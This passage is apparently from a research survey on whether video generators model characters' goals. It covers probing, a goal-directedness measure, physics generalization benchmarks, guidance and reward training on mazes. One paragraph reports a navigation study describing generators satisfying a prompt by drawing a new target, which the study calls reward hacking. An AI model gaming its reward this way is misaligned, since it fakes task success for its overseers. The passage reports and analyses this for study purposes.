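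Researchers would first need to find a candidate for the network's internal representation of the dog's goal. A probe trained on clips made from the prompts "the dog wants the ball" and "the dog wants the stick" could find one, but it might only detect the noun. The probe should therefore also work when the goal is shown by something other than the prompt, such as the dog's gaze in the first frame or earlier footage of it playing with the ball. Some clips should show the dog trying to get the ball but failing because the pen has no opening. A probe that only detects how a clip ends would get these wrong.

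For the intervention, the researchers would keep the first frame, prompt and seed fixed, using a seed that normally sends the dog to the ball. The prompt would be neutral, perhaps "the dog goes after one of the toys", because a prompt that named the ball might steer the dog back towards it at every step. The researchers would then switch the suspected state to "stick" during the first few denoising steps, before the dog's route has settled.

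If the dog now runs round the right-hand pen, enters through the opening and takes the stick, the altered state has changed the dog's destination and the rest of the network has supplied a suitable route. If the dog runs into the near side of the pen, the state probably represents a direction or an attraction to an object. If the stick turns into a ball, the change has affected the toys' appearance instead of the dog's purpose. The researchers would repeat the test with the openings in other places, and with random changes of the same size to check that the effect depends on the specific change they made.

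The experiment also needs a generator that can draw the detour. Wan2.2 rarely got the elf round a nearby lake, so a dog that fails to get round the pen after the switch might also fail when the prompt names the stick. Researchers would first have to measure how often the dog fails with that prompt, then compare that rate with the failure rate after the switch.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a system can pursue a goal without storing it. They cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, a signal that can guide behaviour towards several different outcomes. A generator might similarly track progress through a game of fetch without having a separate state for the ball that researchers could swap. They also point out that a goal may lie partly outside the agent.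 A mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow has no complete representation of cheese. A dog in a clip might likewise be guided by a state that represents "small round thing". Placing an orange beside the ball would help reveal this.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to tell from each network's weights (its learned settings) which task it had learned. Their probes did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. But separately trained networks can solve the same task with very different weights. A probe for the dog's target would compare activations within one network, where a pattern can keep its meaning from clip to clip, so their result is weak evidence about whether such a probe would work.

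### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Researchers can also ask how goal-directed some behaviour looks without opening the network. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. They describe a goal by a utility function U, which gives each outcome a value, and measure how much better than blind guessing we can predict the system by assuming that it pursues U:

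MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

The abbreviation stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. π is the system's actual behaviour, D is a decision, |D| is the number of options, and Pa_D is whatever the decision can depend on. Π_U is a set of model behaviours. For each level of success at U, it contains the most random behaviour that reaches that level, so an agent can count as goal-directed without being very successful at U. The formula takes the score of the model behaviour that best predicts the actual choices and subtracts the score of a uniform guess.

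For a single decision, the model behaviours have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where s is the situation and β controls how reliably the agent takes the better option, as it did in Baker and colleagues' planner. In the example that MacDermott and colleagues give, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards its cheese 80% of the time. The best model behaviour also predicts 80%. With natural logarithms its average score is −0.50, while a uniform guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

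### The same clips with two utilities

Now take a generator that draws a character at a fork in a maze. The gift is at the end of the left corridor in half of the mazes and the right corridor in the rest, and the character turns towards it in 95% of clips. Let U be 1 if the character reaches the gift and 0 if it doesn't. The best model behaviour predicts the right turn with 95% probability, which gives

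0.95 · ln 0.95 + 0.05 · ln 0.05 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.20 + 0.69 = 0.49

The moves are strongly goal-directed with respect to the gift.

The second utility concerns something outside the clip. Suppose that half of the viewers order another clip only if the character turns left, and the other half only if it turns right. A note in the prompt specifies which kind of viewer will see the clip, and the kind of viewer has nothing to do with where the gift is. Let U be 1 if the viewer orders another clip. The generator ignores the note, so its clips come out like this:

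| Gift | Turn that leads to another order | Character turns left | Viewer orders again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 95% | 95% |
| Left | Right | 95% | 5% |
| Right | Left | 5% | 5% |
| Right | Right | 5% | 95% |

The four cases are equally common, so the turn matches the viewer's preference half the time. Treating orders as the generator's goal therefore doesn't help us predict the turn. The best prediction is a coin toss, and the measure is ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0. The two calculations use the same decisions but different utilities. A generator that instead followed the note in 95% of clips would score 0.49 for orders and zero for the gift.

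MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure is always zero when a system's decisions don't affect the utility, so if nobody ever saw the clips, the second figure would be zero whatever the generator did.

The figure can still be positive by accident. Suppose every viewer ordered another clip after a left turn, and the gift happened to be on the left in 80% of the mazes. The character would turn left 77% of the time, and the measure for orders would be about 0.15, even though the generator ignored the viewers. Researchers therefore have to vary what the viewers reward separately from everything else in the clip.

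The score for the gift doesn't show where a goal is located. It would be the same if a human animator had drawn the character's turns, or if the network had copied them from similar mazes. It would also be 0.49 if the character turned away from the gift 95% of the time, because the measure treats consistent avoidance like consistent pursuit. The score also depends on how difficult the task is. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the score of the best possible behaviour fell, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a purpose. A character that crosses an open room should therefore score lower than one that gets through a maze.

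Applying the measure to a drawn character also requires assuming that the character's turn determines where it ends up. This is true in a real maze, but in a generated clip the turn and the arrival are both parts of the output, and a joint generator forms them together. MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a system on its own output, because every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does. The figure of 0.49 makes sense only if we treat the turn as the decision and the drawn maze as its surroundings. With a sequential generator, researchers could check this by overwriting the turn and letting the clip continue. If the gift appeared beside the character whichever way it turned, the turn would not affect the utility, and the score for the gift would also be zero.

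A score of zero for orders also applies only to orders. Rajcic and Søgaard object that a mouse in a maze without cheese scores zero even if it is searching for some. MacDermott and colleagues describe the measure as evidence about goals, and that evidence may be missing because nobody thought to measure the right variable. A generator that ignored orders could still favour clips that people watch to the end, and detecting this would require a separate calculation with that utility.

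## Copying seen cases or learning general dynamics

Researchers can't tell whether a generator computed a character's route or copied it from a similar clip unless they know what was in its training data, and for large generators they rarely do. They can avoid this problem in physics by simulating moving balls, training a small generator on those clips alone, and comparing its output with the exact answer.

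### Generators trained only on simulated balls

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, did this with flat, coloured shapes. In the simplest clips, a ball crosses the screen at a constant speed. In others, two balls collide, or a ball flies off sideways and falls. The generator receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out how fast each ball is moving, and has to produce the remaining 29 of the clip's 32 frames. A program then measures the balls' speeds in the output, and the error is the average difference between these and the simulated speeds.

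The training clips had speeds between 1 and 4 units and radii between 0.7 and 1.5. Within these ranges, the generators did almost perfectly on clips they hadn't seen. For constant motion, a network with 310 million parameters trained on three million clips had an error of 0.012. The measuring program has an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own clips, so there was little left to improve.

When the balls were slower, faster, smaller or larger than any in training, the same network's error was 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data didn't reliably help. A smaller network's error was 0.433 with 30,000 training clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million. A larger network didn't help either, nor did starting from a pretrained generator. When Kang and colleagues further trained Stable Video Diffusion, an open model, on the constant-motion clips, its error was 0.051 inside the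 training ranges and 0.908 outside them.

In another experiment, researchers trained a generator on slow balls, with speeds from 1.0 to 1.25, and fast ones, from 3.75 to 4.0, with none in between. When the first frames showed a ball at a middling speed, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down until it resembled the training clips. A generator that had learned that a rolling ball keeps its speed wouldn't have needed examples of every speed. When the gap was narrower, the generator handled most of the missing speeds correctly. It also handled collisions at new pairs of speeds when training examples surrounded those pairs, but did badly on pairs beyond the outermost examples.

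### New combinations of familiar things

Another experiment in the same study had a more encouraging result. Kang and colleagues built scenes from a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, which fall and knock into each other. Of the 70 possible sets of four, they kept 10 for testing and trained generators on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 clips of each set. Ten people then judged whether the generated clips obeyed physical laws.

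| Network settings | Sets in training | Implausible clips, familiar sets | Implausible clips, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Even the six training sets included every pairing of object types, but the generator still failed on two-thirds of the clips from new sets. With sixty training sets, it failed on a tenth of those clips, and the larger network did better than the smaller one. The researchers conclude that variety matters more than the amount of data. Their design can't fully separate the two, because ten times as many sets also meant ten times as many different clips, although the number of training steps stayed the same.

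Simpler scenes gave similar results. One generator was trained on clips of a blue square moving past a stationary red ball, and of a red ball bouncing off a wall near a stationary blue square. It correctly generated both objects moving at once, which no training clip showed.

So these generators could recombine events they had seen but couldn't extend a law of motion to new speeds or sizes. The second failure may matter less for a large generator such as Wan2.2-14B, which has about thirty times as many parameters as the largest network in this study and whose training clips cover far more situations. Everyday scenes probably require new combinations of familiar things much more often than speeds outside the range of all recorded video.

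### Which training example the generator follows

Kang and colleagues argue that outside the training range their generators rely on case-based generalization, imitating the most similar training example. To test this, they trained one generator on clips of fast balls moving from left to right and another on the same clips plus their mirror images. They then gave both generators opening frames of slow balls moving right. The first kept the balls moving right, often too fast, while the second sometimes made a ball turn round after the opening frames and move left.

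Mirrored clips wouldn't affect a generator that had learned a general law, so the reversals are good evidence that particular examples influence the output. They are weaker evidence that the generator follows the *nearest* example. The slowest training speed was 2.5, and a ball moving right at 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. The generator must have matched on something other than velocity or sometimes followed an example that wasn't the closest.

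The researchers tested which attributes the generator relies on most when it matches a new case to its training examples. They trained it on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. Right after the opening frames, the blue ball became a blue square. Red squares likewise turned into red balls, and there were no exceptions in 1,400 tests. When the training data contained only small red balls and large blue ones, the generator changed the size of a large red ball and kept its colour. From six such comparisons, the researchers ranked colour first, followed by size, velocity and shape.

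Some parts of the ranking are less certain than others. When the researchers repeated some of the tests with a different encoder, the generator usually kept both the size and the velocity it was shown, and favoured size only slightly, at extreme values. The order presumably also depends on how far apart the values are. Red and blue are very different colours, and a large difference in size might have outweighed colour if the test had used two similar reds.

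In these transformations, the generator changed an object to fit a pattern from its training data. If something similar happens in clips with characters, an obstacle might vanish, or the object a character wants might change into another one.

### Asking for a different gravity

In those experiments, the opening frames showed the ball's speed, but users of ordinary generators are more likely to describe the physics they want in words. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PHYSWEEP*, tested whether three open generators, LTX-Video, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter, follow such descriptions. They drew simple scenes, such as a disk about to fall, and wrote prompts that called for different strengths of gravity, for instance by setting the scene on the Moon or Jupiter. A program tracked the disk in the generated clip, fitted a curve to its path and calculated the gravity that would produce it. Other scenes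 varied the friction on a slope, the bounciness of a ball, the stiffness of a spring, and the frequency and damping of a pendulum.

On clips from a physics simulator, the recovered values followed the true ones almost exactly. On CogVideoX's clips, the recovered gravity hardly changed when prompts requested values from 5 to 15 metres per second squared. The disk always accelerated at about 11.4 with one seed and about 7.1 with another. Its motion was smooth and fitted the equations of a falling object well, but with the wrong value for gravity.

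Earlier work had suggested two ways in which a generator might miss the requested value. It might follow requests within the range common in training and stick at the edge of that range for anything higher:

recovered = min(requested, edge)

If the edge is 15, a request for 12 gives 12 and a request for 25 gives 15. Alternatively, the generator might pull every request towards a single default:

recovered = α · requested + (1 − α) · default

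With Earth's gravity of 9.8 as the default and α at 0.5, a request for 5 gives 7.4 and a request for 15 gives 12.4. Both formulas give the same answer for every seed, so neither describes what CogVideoX did. Khanbayov and Kurban propose a third, in which the seed z picks the value and the request has no influence:

recovered = c(z) + small error

Averaging over seeds would hide this. The mean of 11.4 and 7.1 is 9.25, close to Earth's gravity, but nothing in either clip falls at that rate.

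The evidence against a single default is weaker for other scenes. The researchers accept one of the older formulas only if it explains some of the variation in the recovered values. A generator that always returned the same value would also fail this test, because there would be no variation to explain, so failing it does not rule out a single default. The evidence against one is that different seeds give clearly different values, as they do for gravity in CogVideoX. For bouncing balls, CogVideoX is close to having a single default in practice. Every measurable clip had a bounciness between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 means the ball loses no speed, although the requests went as low as 0.2.

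The result rules out copying the example nearest to the *requested* gravity, but not copying in general. If the words about gravity have almost no effect, the initial noise could still lead each clip towards a different familiar kind of fall. The elf's route also depended mostly on the initial noise, so its large influence isn't specific to physics.

The study has other limits. Its scenes are plain drawings, very different from the footage these generators learned from, and two of the models have newer versions. In ten of the 18 combinations of model and parameter, the program couldn't measure any clips, mostly because they were too short to show a pendulum or spring completing its motion. Eight combinations had enough data to look for an effect of the seed, and five clearly showed one, three of them with bouncing balls. In most cases, the estimates of how far the output follows the request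 are also too imprecise to rule out that it responds.

Captions rarely state the strength of gravity, so the generators may not connect words about gravity with motion. DynamiCrafter was the only model the researchers could also test with extra frames that implied the motion. Given those frames, it drew disks that barely fell. One model is too little evidence to show whether words are the main problem.

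### Larger and newer generators

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysResponse*, gave similar requests to ten generators, including Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5, but used more realistic scenes in which several household objects interact. They replayed each scene in a simulator with different values until the simulated motion matched the generated motion. The most accurate generator for gravity, MiniMax-H3, had a typical error of 73.5%, while the same procedure gave an error of 3.6% on correct videos. In one MiniMax-H3 clip meant to show the Moon's gravity, objects fell slightly faster than they would on Earth. The researchers used only one seed, so their results can't show whether the seed determined these values.

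They also looked for pairs of conditions that lead to different events. In one scene, a book tips a can onto a shelf only if the book is moving fast enough. When the prompts described the outcome, the best generator got both events right in 42.1% of the pairs that could be scored. Without that description, no generator scored above 12%.

A different approach avoids having to recover physical units from a video. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, put two objects in each clip and checked the relation between them. Two blocks of different weights on identical ramps, for example, should reach the bottom together. If they arrive at times t₁ and t₂, the score is

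S = 1 − |t₁ − t₂| / (t₁ + t₂)

Arrivals after two and three seconds score 0.8. The best of the six generators, Wan2.2-14B, averaged 0.419 over eight kinds of motion, although all six scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality.

| Generator | Free fall | Bouncing | Friction | Momentum | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-5B | 0.220 | 0.158 | 0.307 | 0.067 | 0.205 |
| Wan2.2-14B | 0.540 | 0.504 | 0.709 | 0.017 | 0.419 |
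| Cosmos-2.5-2B | 0.378 | 0.272 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 0.148 |
| Cosmos-2.5-14B | 0.365 | 0.179 | 0.319 | 0.015 | 0.199 |

Some of these scores are too low for wrong physics to be the only cause. The momentum score is the share of scenes in which the correct block slides farther. Random guessing would score about half, but Veo 3.1 scored zero. Blocks that never move or objects that disappear could explain this, and Thozhiyoor and colleagues acknowledge that they don't separate such faults from violations of physical laws. Wan2.2's overall score doubled between the smaller and the larger version, which contradicts their claim that larger networks aren't more physically consistent. NVIDIA's larger Cosmos models did better on some kinds of motion and worse on others.

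The longest record of progress comes from Physics-IQ, a benchmark built from 66 filmed experiments. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. In one experiment, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. The generator is given the start of the recording and produces the next five seconds. A program then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated clip and in the recording. A score of 100% means the generated clip is as close to the recording as a second take of the same experiment. The best of the early models scored 29.5%.

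According to *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's newer model scores 43.8 when given a single starting frame and 59.7 when given three seconds of video. If a separate reward model picks the best of several attempts, the scores rise to 48.9 and 63.4. These are NVIDIA's own figures, but they show considerable improvement in about a year and a half.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* and revised 57.6% of its samples. When they retested six generators, about four of the fifteen pairs changed order, so small differences between generators on the original test mean little. Later work such as *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026) uses the revised version, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

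### Evidence of more general learning

Targeted training also helps. Li and colleagues further trained the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 on simulated clips from PhysResponse, then tested it on four types of interaction left out of the training. The error in gravity fell from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%, depending on the version, and the error in initial speed fell from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%. The generator must have learned something that carries over from one interaction to another. But the new interactions used the same objects and ranges of values as the training clips, so the test again covered only new combinations of familiar elements.

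Evidence on whether large generators can chain several physical laws is mixed. *Apple-π* (2026) tests cases such as a slope that launches an object into the air, and finds that generators do poorly overall. The best video model averaged 0.473. Wan2.2 scored lower on chained laws (0.200) than on any single type of law, but a variant, VBVR-Wan2.2, scored higher on chained laws (0.387) than on gravity alone (0.347) or collisions alone (0.375). These averages include tasks such as copying numbers from the picture, so they don't measure motion alone.

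The broadest transfer comes from a generator retrained to analyse videos rather than make them. In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained Wan2.1 for tasks such as estimating how far away each part of a scene is. A model retrained only on synthetic clips of people also worked on real animals and robots. A model that started from random weights instead of Wan2.1's hardly learned anything, so the generator must already have contained features that apply to many kinds of body.

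The retraining data contained no animals, but Wan2.1 had presumably seen plenty of them before. Wang and colleagues also show this transfer only through examples and don't measure it, and recognising the shape of a cat's body is different from generating what the cat does next. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a network that only stores separate clips.

### What a copier of purposeful clips would do

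A generator could produce purposeful behaviour, like rolling balls, either by copying seen cases or by learning general dynamics. If it copies, it might have no representation of what its characters want and just follow the most similar training clips of people and animals getting things. It would then do well in familiar scenes but should fail in recognisable ways when the scene changes.

If the glass in a kitchen scene is in an unusual place, a generator that copies seen cases by matching mainly on overall appearance would still move the woman's hand to where glasses usually stand. The glass might also slide to meet her hand, because that restores the familiar ending. Something like this happened in Newman and colleagues' mazes, where the gift sometimes moved to the elf. The benchmarks with human characters don't vary the goal object's position while keeping the motive fixed, so we can't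 tell from them how common this is.

A model that copies clips it has seen would tend to respond to an unfamiliar obstacle with the direct approach that works when nothing is in the way. The elf usually took this approach in the decoy mazes, but that doesn't show that the model was copying, because a simple rule that moves the elf towards the gift over open ground would fail there too.

A generator that copies its training clips should also have trouble with routes longer than the ones in those clips. Success in the mazes did collapse at about 12 moves, but nobody has reported how long the routes in Wan2.2's training clips were. The elf got much farther when each new clip started where the last had ended. This suggests that the generator can produce short stretches of a route in new surroundings but has difficulty joining many of them in one clip.

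Veo 3.1's results on the paired prompts in MindWorldBench are evidence against the idea that it copies cases it has seen by matching only the picture. A model that copied by matching captions as well could do equally well, although it would tend to show the omniscient bias.

Together, these results suggest that the generators are more likely to be recombining short, familiar pieces of behaviour than copying whole clips or finding routes by a general method. This reading is tentative because none of the tests controlled what the generators had seen.

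The method that Kang and colleagues used for physics could provide that control. Researchers could train a small generator from scratch on videos of simple figures that walk around walls to a ball or a stick, with captions naming the target. In the training videos, red figures would always walk to the ball and blue figures to the stick, and some arrangements of walls would never appear. Researchers would then test the generator on a red figure in one of those unseen arrangements, with the caption "wants the stick".

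If the figure went to the ball, or the stick turned into a ball, colour would have outweighed the goal stated in the caption, much as it outweighed shape. If the figure reached the stick by a route that fitted the new walls, the generator could not have copied the whole behaviour from any one training clip. It would have had to combine the stated goal with a layout it had never seen.

### Why bad physics doesn't rule out goals

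The physics results could be taken as evidence that generators haven't learned to model goals, which seem harder to learn than physics. Every recorded object obeys the same laws of motion, many of them simple, while goals differ from one character to the next and never appear in the picture.

One problem is that the two kinds of test require different precision. A physics test may require an object to fall at exactly the right rate, whereas a dog can fetch a ball at almost any speed. Li and colleagues could score both gravity and the resulting event in 2,385 PhysResponse cases. In 929 of them (39%), gravity was far off but the event was still right. If objects can hit the right target under the wrong gravity, a character might also reach the right object while moving in a physically impossible way.

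Animators regularly break the laws of motion in cartoons while keeping a character's goal consistent. A character chasing someone, for example, can run off a cliff and hang in the air before falling. Training clips may well include cartoons, and a generator that reproduced them accurately would need to show the character pursuing its goal even when its motion is physically impossible.

Physical errors in a model's videos don't prove that the network lacks the relevant information. Esmati and colleagues' probes could usually tell possible events from impossible ones using the activations of a small Wan model, although later Wan models often break physical relations in Principia's tests. A model might likewise represent information about goals that its output doesn't show.

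Many of the failures in physics come from quantities, such as speed, that fall outside the training range. New situations involving goals are more often new combinations of familiar things, such as a familiar dog, ball and fence with the gate in a different place. Generators handle new combinations better than out-of-range values, and they improved sharply when training became more varied.

The physics results still weaken one argument for goal representations. A general rule would help a generator in situations it has never seen, but training rewards only accuracy on its training clips, so a network can predict familiar motion almost perfectly without learning the law behind it. Accurate clips of dogs running to balls are likewise poor evidence that the network has a general method for computing a route from a goal.

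Bad physics also makes the tests of purpose harder to interpret. If things often pass through walls in a generator's clips, a character that walks through one may be taking the shortest available route. Researchers can check this by replacing the character with a rolling ball. If the ball also passes through the wall, the fault is in how the generator handles solid objects. If the ball stops and the character doesn't, poor physics can't explain why the character didn't go round the wall.

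## How prompts and reward training push a clip towards an outcome

A character in a generated clip may get what it was after for reasons unrelated to its own actions. Suppose the prompt is "a basketball player shoots and scores". The clip matches the prompt if the player throws the ball well and it goes in. It also matches if he throws it wide and the ball swerves into the hoop, but then the score is due to the prompt rather than his throw.

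OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the announcement of its second video generator, calls earlier models "overoptimistic". OpenAI says that when a basketball player missed a shot in those models, the ball might teleport to the hoop, whereas in Sora 2 it rebounds off the backboard. The company argues that a useful simulator has to model failure as well as success.

### Goals that move to the character

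Something similar happened in Newman and colleagues' mazes, where some gifts moved to the elf. In one clip, the gift jumps from the far corner to a square beside the elf. In another, a second elf appears near the gift and reaches it while the original elf is still stranded. Under the prompt, the clip had to end with the elf touching the gift, without new characters or changes to the maze. Newman's team tracked the gift as well as the elf and counted clips with a moving gift as failures.

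They suggest that the gift moves when the route is too long to fit into the clip. Results from two small mazes support this. In both, the elf and the gift were only two squares apart, but lakes between them forced a detour of eight moves. The elf found the detour in 29% of clips, and the gift moved in 80% of the failures. However, the gift also moved in mazes where the elf needed only one or two moves to reach it. About 40% of those clips failed, and a third of those failures occurred because the gift moved, which a lack of time can't explain. The counts may also exaggerate how often a moving gift was the main problem, since a clip in which the gift moved and the elf entered a lake counted only as a moved gift.

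*NavDreamer* (2026), which uses video generators for navigation, reports the same kind of error with a moving camera. The task is to reach a distant tree within five seconds. If the camera moves too slowly, the generator may draw a new tree in front of it, or zoom so that the view seems to rush closer. *NavDreamer* calls this reward hacking, which usually means earning a high score without doing the intended task. But a generator could do this without being trained on scores, because a tree in front of the camera matches the prompt.

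### The "internal agent" in Sora 2

OpenAI also makes the stronger claim that Sora 2's errors often appear to be "mistakes of the internal agent that Sora 2 is implicitly modeling". A player who throws wide and then runs for the rebound looks like someone who tried to score and failed. OpenAI may mean only that, or it may mean that the network has a state representing what the player is trying to do. It reports no experiment that would distinguish these readings, and it has since withdrawn the Sora product, which makes the claim harder to test.

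A missed basketball shot that obeys the laws of physics is weak evidence that the generator represents the player's aim. Recordings of basketball contain plenty of misses, so the generator could learn what they look like without representing anyone's aim. A more informative test would use prompts about professionals and beginners at different distances from the hoop, without specifying whether the shot goes in. If the misses are the player's mistakes, beginners should miss more often than professionals, long shots should miss more often than short ones, and the ball should usually land near the rim. Rendering faults, such as a ball that changes size, shouldn't depend on the player's skill. But the generator could also learn this pattern from footage of beginners and professionals, so the result would show that it models skill without showing that it represents the player's goal.

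### How guidance strengthens the prompt

Most generators use guidance, which could explain part of the pull towards the requested outcome. It multiplies the difference between the velocities with and without the prompt, v(zₖ, k, c) − v(zₖ, k, ∅), by the strength ω, and ω = 1 leaves the prompt at its normal strength. For an ideal network, this difference equals

−(k / (1 − k)) · ∇ log p(c | zₖ)

where p(c | zₖ) is the probability that the prompt describes the clip, given its noisy version, and ∇ is the direction in which the logarithm of that probability rises fastest. The program steps against the velocity, so the minus signs cancel and each step moves the clip towards a better match with the prompt. A larger ω makes this push stronger. In effect, guidance aims to draw clips with probabilities proportional to

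p(clip) · p(c | clip)^ω

Suppose that without a prompt, 40% of clips show a player making his shot. The prompt "he scores" fits a clip of a hit with probability 0.9 and a clip of a miss with probability 0.1. At ω = 1, hits have a weight of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and misses have a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so about 86% of clips show a hit. At ω = 3, the weights are 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.2916 and 0.6 × 0.1³ = 0.0006, and the share of hits rises to about 99.8% with no change in the player's skill.

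Real guidance only approximates this. During generation, the network evaluates a noisy clip that could still become a hit or a miss. If a hit has a 40% chance at that point, the prompt fits with probability 0.42 on average. Guidance at ω = 3 uses the cube of that average, about 0.07, but the formula for finished clips uses the average of the cubes, about 0.29. The network's own errors and the limited number of steps add to the discrepancy.

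The same arithmetic shows how guidance could make a ball swerve. Suppose the ball's path has already formed and is heading wide, and that 99% of the possible continuations show a miss and 1% show the ball bending into the hoop. The swerve has a probability of about 8% with the prompt at its normal strength and about 88% at ω = 3. Something similar may happen in a maze whose route is too long for the network to draw. Hardly any of the clips the network can produce show a legal solution, so the most likely way for the elf to end up touching the gift may be for the gift to move.

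This explanation is untested for the mazes. Newman and colleagues kept each model's default guidance, 3.5 for Wan2.2 and 6.0 for HunyuanVideo. In the smallest mazes, clips that broke the rules made up 32.5% of Wan2.2's failures and 77.5% of HunyuanVideo's, which fits the idea that stronger guidance leads to more rule-breaking. But HunyuanVideo also took eight denoising steps instead of 40, and Newman's team attributes the rule-breaking to the shortened process. Researchers could separate the two effects by varying ω in one model, with the same mazes and seeds, and counting how often the gift moves.

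### When the prompt asks for failure

A video model can show success even when the prompt asks for failure. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for video models of robots, describes a case in which the prompt specified that the robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the model showed a clean grasp and a successful lift. Unlike the clip of the teleporting ball, this one contradicted its prompt. According to *MiraBench*, the model reproduced the usual ending because training clips mostly show successful attempts.

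Stating the correct result in a prompt also has limited influence. *SciWorldBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of videos showing scientific experiments, where a changed condition should produce a different result. Even when the prompts gave the correct results, the best of six open models got both videos right in only 33.3% of pairs. The models tended to show the same result in both. This fits the PhysResponse finding that describing the outcome helped generators but did not make them reliable.

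The prompt can't shift the odds of success much if the network has barely learned the difference between "lifts the carton" and "fails to lift the carton". More varied training clips might help. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) proposes altering the actions in successful robot demonstrations, running the altered actions to see which fail, and training on the failures as well as the successes.

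A generator can be "overoptimistic" in at least two ways. It may alter the scene to match the prompt, or it may ignore the prompt and show the ending most common in its training clips. Prompting for failure helps to tell these apart, because the first tendency should produce failures and the second should still produce successes.

### Turning a score into training

Reward training changes the network's settings, which guidance leaves alone. The generator makes clips, a scorer gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring clips more likely. The scorer might be a person, a neural network trained on people's ratings, or a program that measures something in the clip.

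A score for the whole clip doesn't show which denoising steps made it high or low. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PhysRVG*, credit a 2023 paper by Black and colleagues, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, with treating denoising as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the noisy clip is the situation and the slightly cleaner clip is the move. The reward arrives after the last step. Methods developed for agents that act over time can then be applied to a generator.

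In 2025, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO brought a method from language models, group relative policy optimization, to flow-matching generators, as *Flash-GRPO* (2026) recounts. They first had to make the sampling steps random. The usual procedure always makes the same moves from the same seed, so training can't learn which alternatives would have scored better. In the version that Zhang's team describes, each step becomes

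zₖ₋Δ = zₖ − Δ · [v + (σ² / 2k) · (zₖ + (1 − k) · v)] + σ · √Δ · η

The expression zₖ + (1 − k) · v is the network's estimate of the noise in the clip. The step removes slightly more of this noise than usual, then adds fresh noise η of strength σ. With an ideal network and very small steps, the range of finished clips stays the same, but each step now has a probability that training can raise or lower.

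The program makes a group of clips from the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If one clip out of eight earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful clip has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight fail, there is nothing to learn from the comparison. Training then maximises the average, over clips and steps, of

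min(r · Aᵢ, clip(r, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · Aᵢ) − β · D

Here r is the new probability of the step divided by its probability when the program made the clip. Raising r for a good clip increases the objective only until r reaches 1 + δ. This limit prevents a few clips from changing the network too much at once. D measures how far the generator has moved from the original, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalised.

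This has the same basic effect as guidance. A generator that perfectly balanced reward against the penalty would draw clips in proportion to

p_original(clip) · exp(R / β)

Suppose that a hit earns 1, a miss earns 0, and the original generator shows hits 40% of the time. At β = 0.5 the share of hits rises to 83%, and at β = 0.1 it exceeds 99.9%. Guidance corresponds to using log p(c | clip) as the reward and 1/ω as β, starting from the generator without a prompt. The actual training method only approaches this balance, because it rescales the rewards and limits each update. The choice of scorer matters so much because the formula favours any clip that scores well. If the scorer only checks whether the ball went through the hoop, a clip in which the ball swerves in mid-air to go in also earns 1.

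### What rewards have improved

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, used this method on mazes. They started from the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2, after other researchers had trained it on videos of solved mazes. For each maze, the program generated eight clips, tracked the character and compared its path with the shortest route. The reward was

R = 0.3 · exact + 0.5 · progress + 0.2 · fidelity

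"Exact" is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. "Progress" is the share of the route that the character completes before its first mistake, so a wrong turn at the seventh of ten steps gives 0.6. "Fidelity" measures how well the maze keeps its appearance from frame to frame. The group tested five kinds of puzzle, including Sokoban, in which the character pushes boxes.

| Puzzle | Exact path before rewards (%) | Exact path after (%) | Goal reached before (%) | Goal reached after (%) |
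|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 33.3 | 61.1 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Irregular maze | 56.9 | 47.9 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| Traps | 38.9 | 90.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3D maze | 65.3 | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sokoban | 4.2 | 30.6 | 69.4 | 68.1 |

After training, the character followed the exact path much more often in four of the five puzzles, but it reached the goal about as often as before. This is consistent with the reward, which scored correct steps and had no separate term for reaching the goal. The gap between the two measures was even larger for Sora 2, which did not have this training. It reached the goal in 75.0% of regular mazes but followed the exact path in 1.4%.

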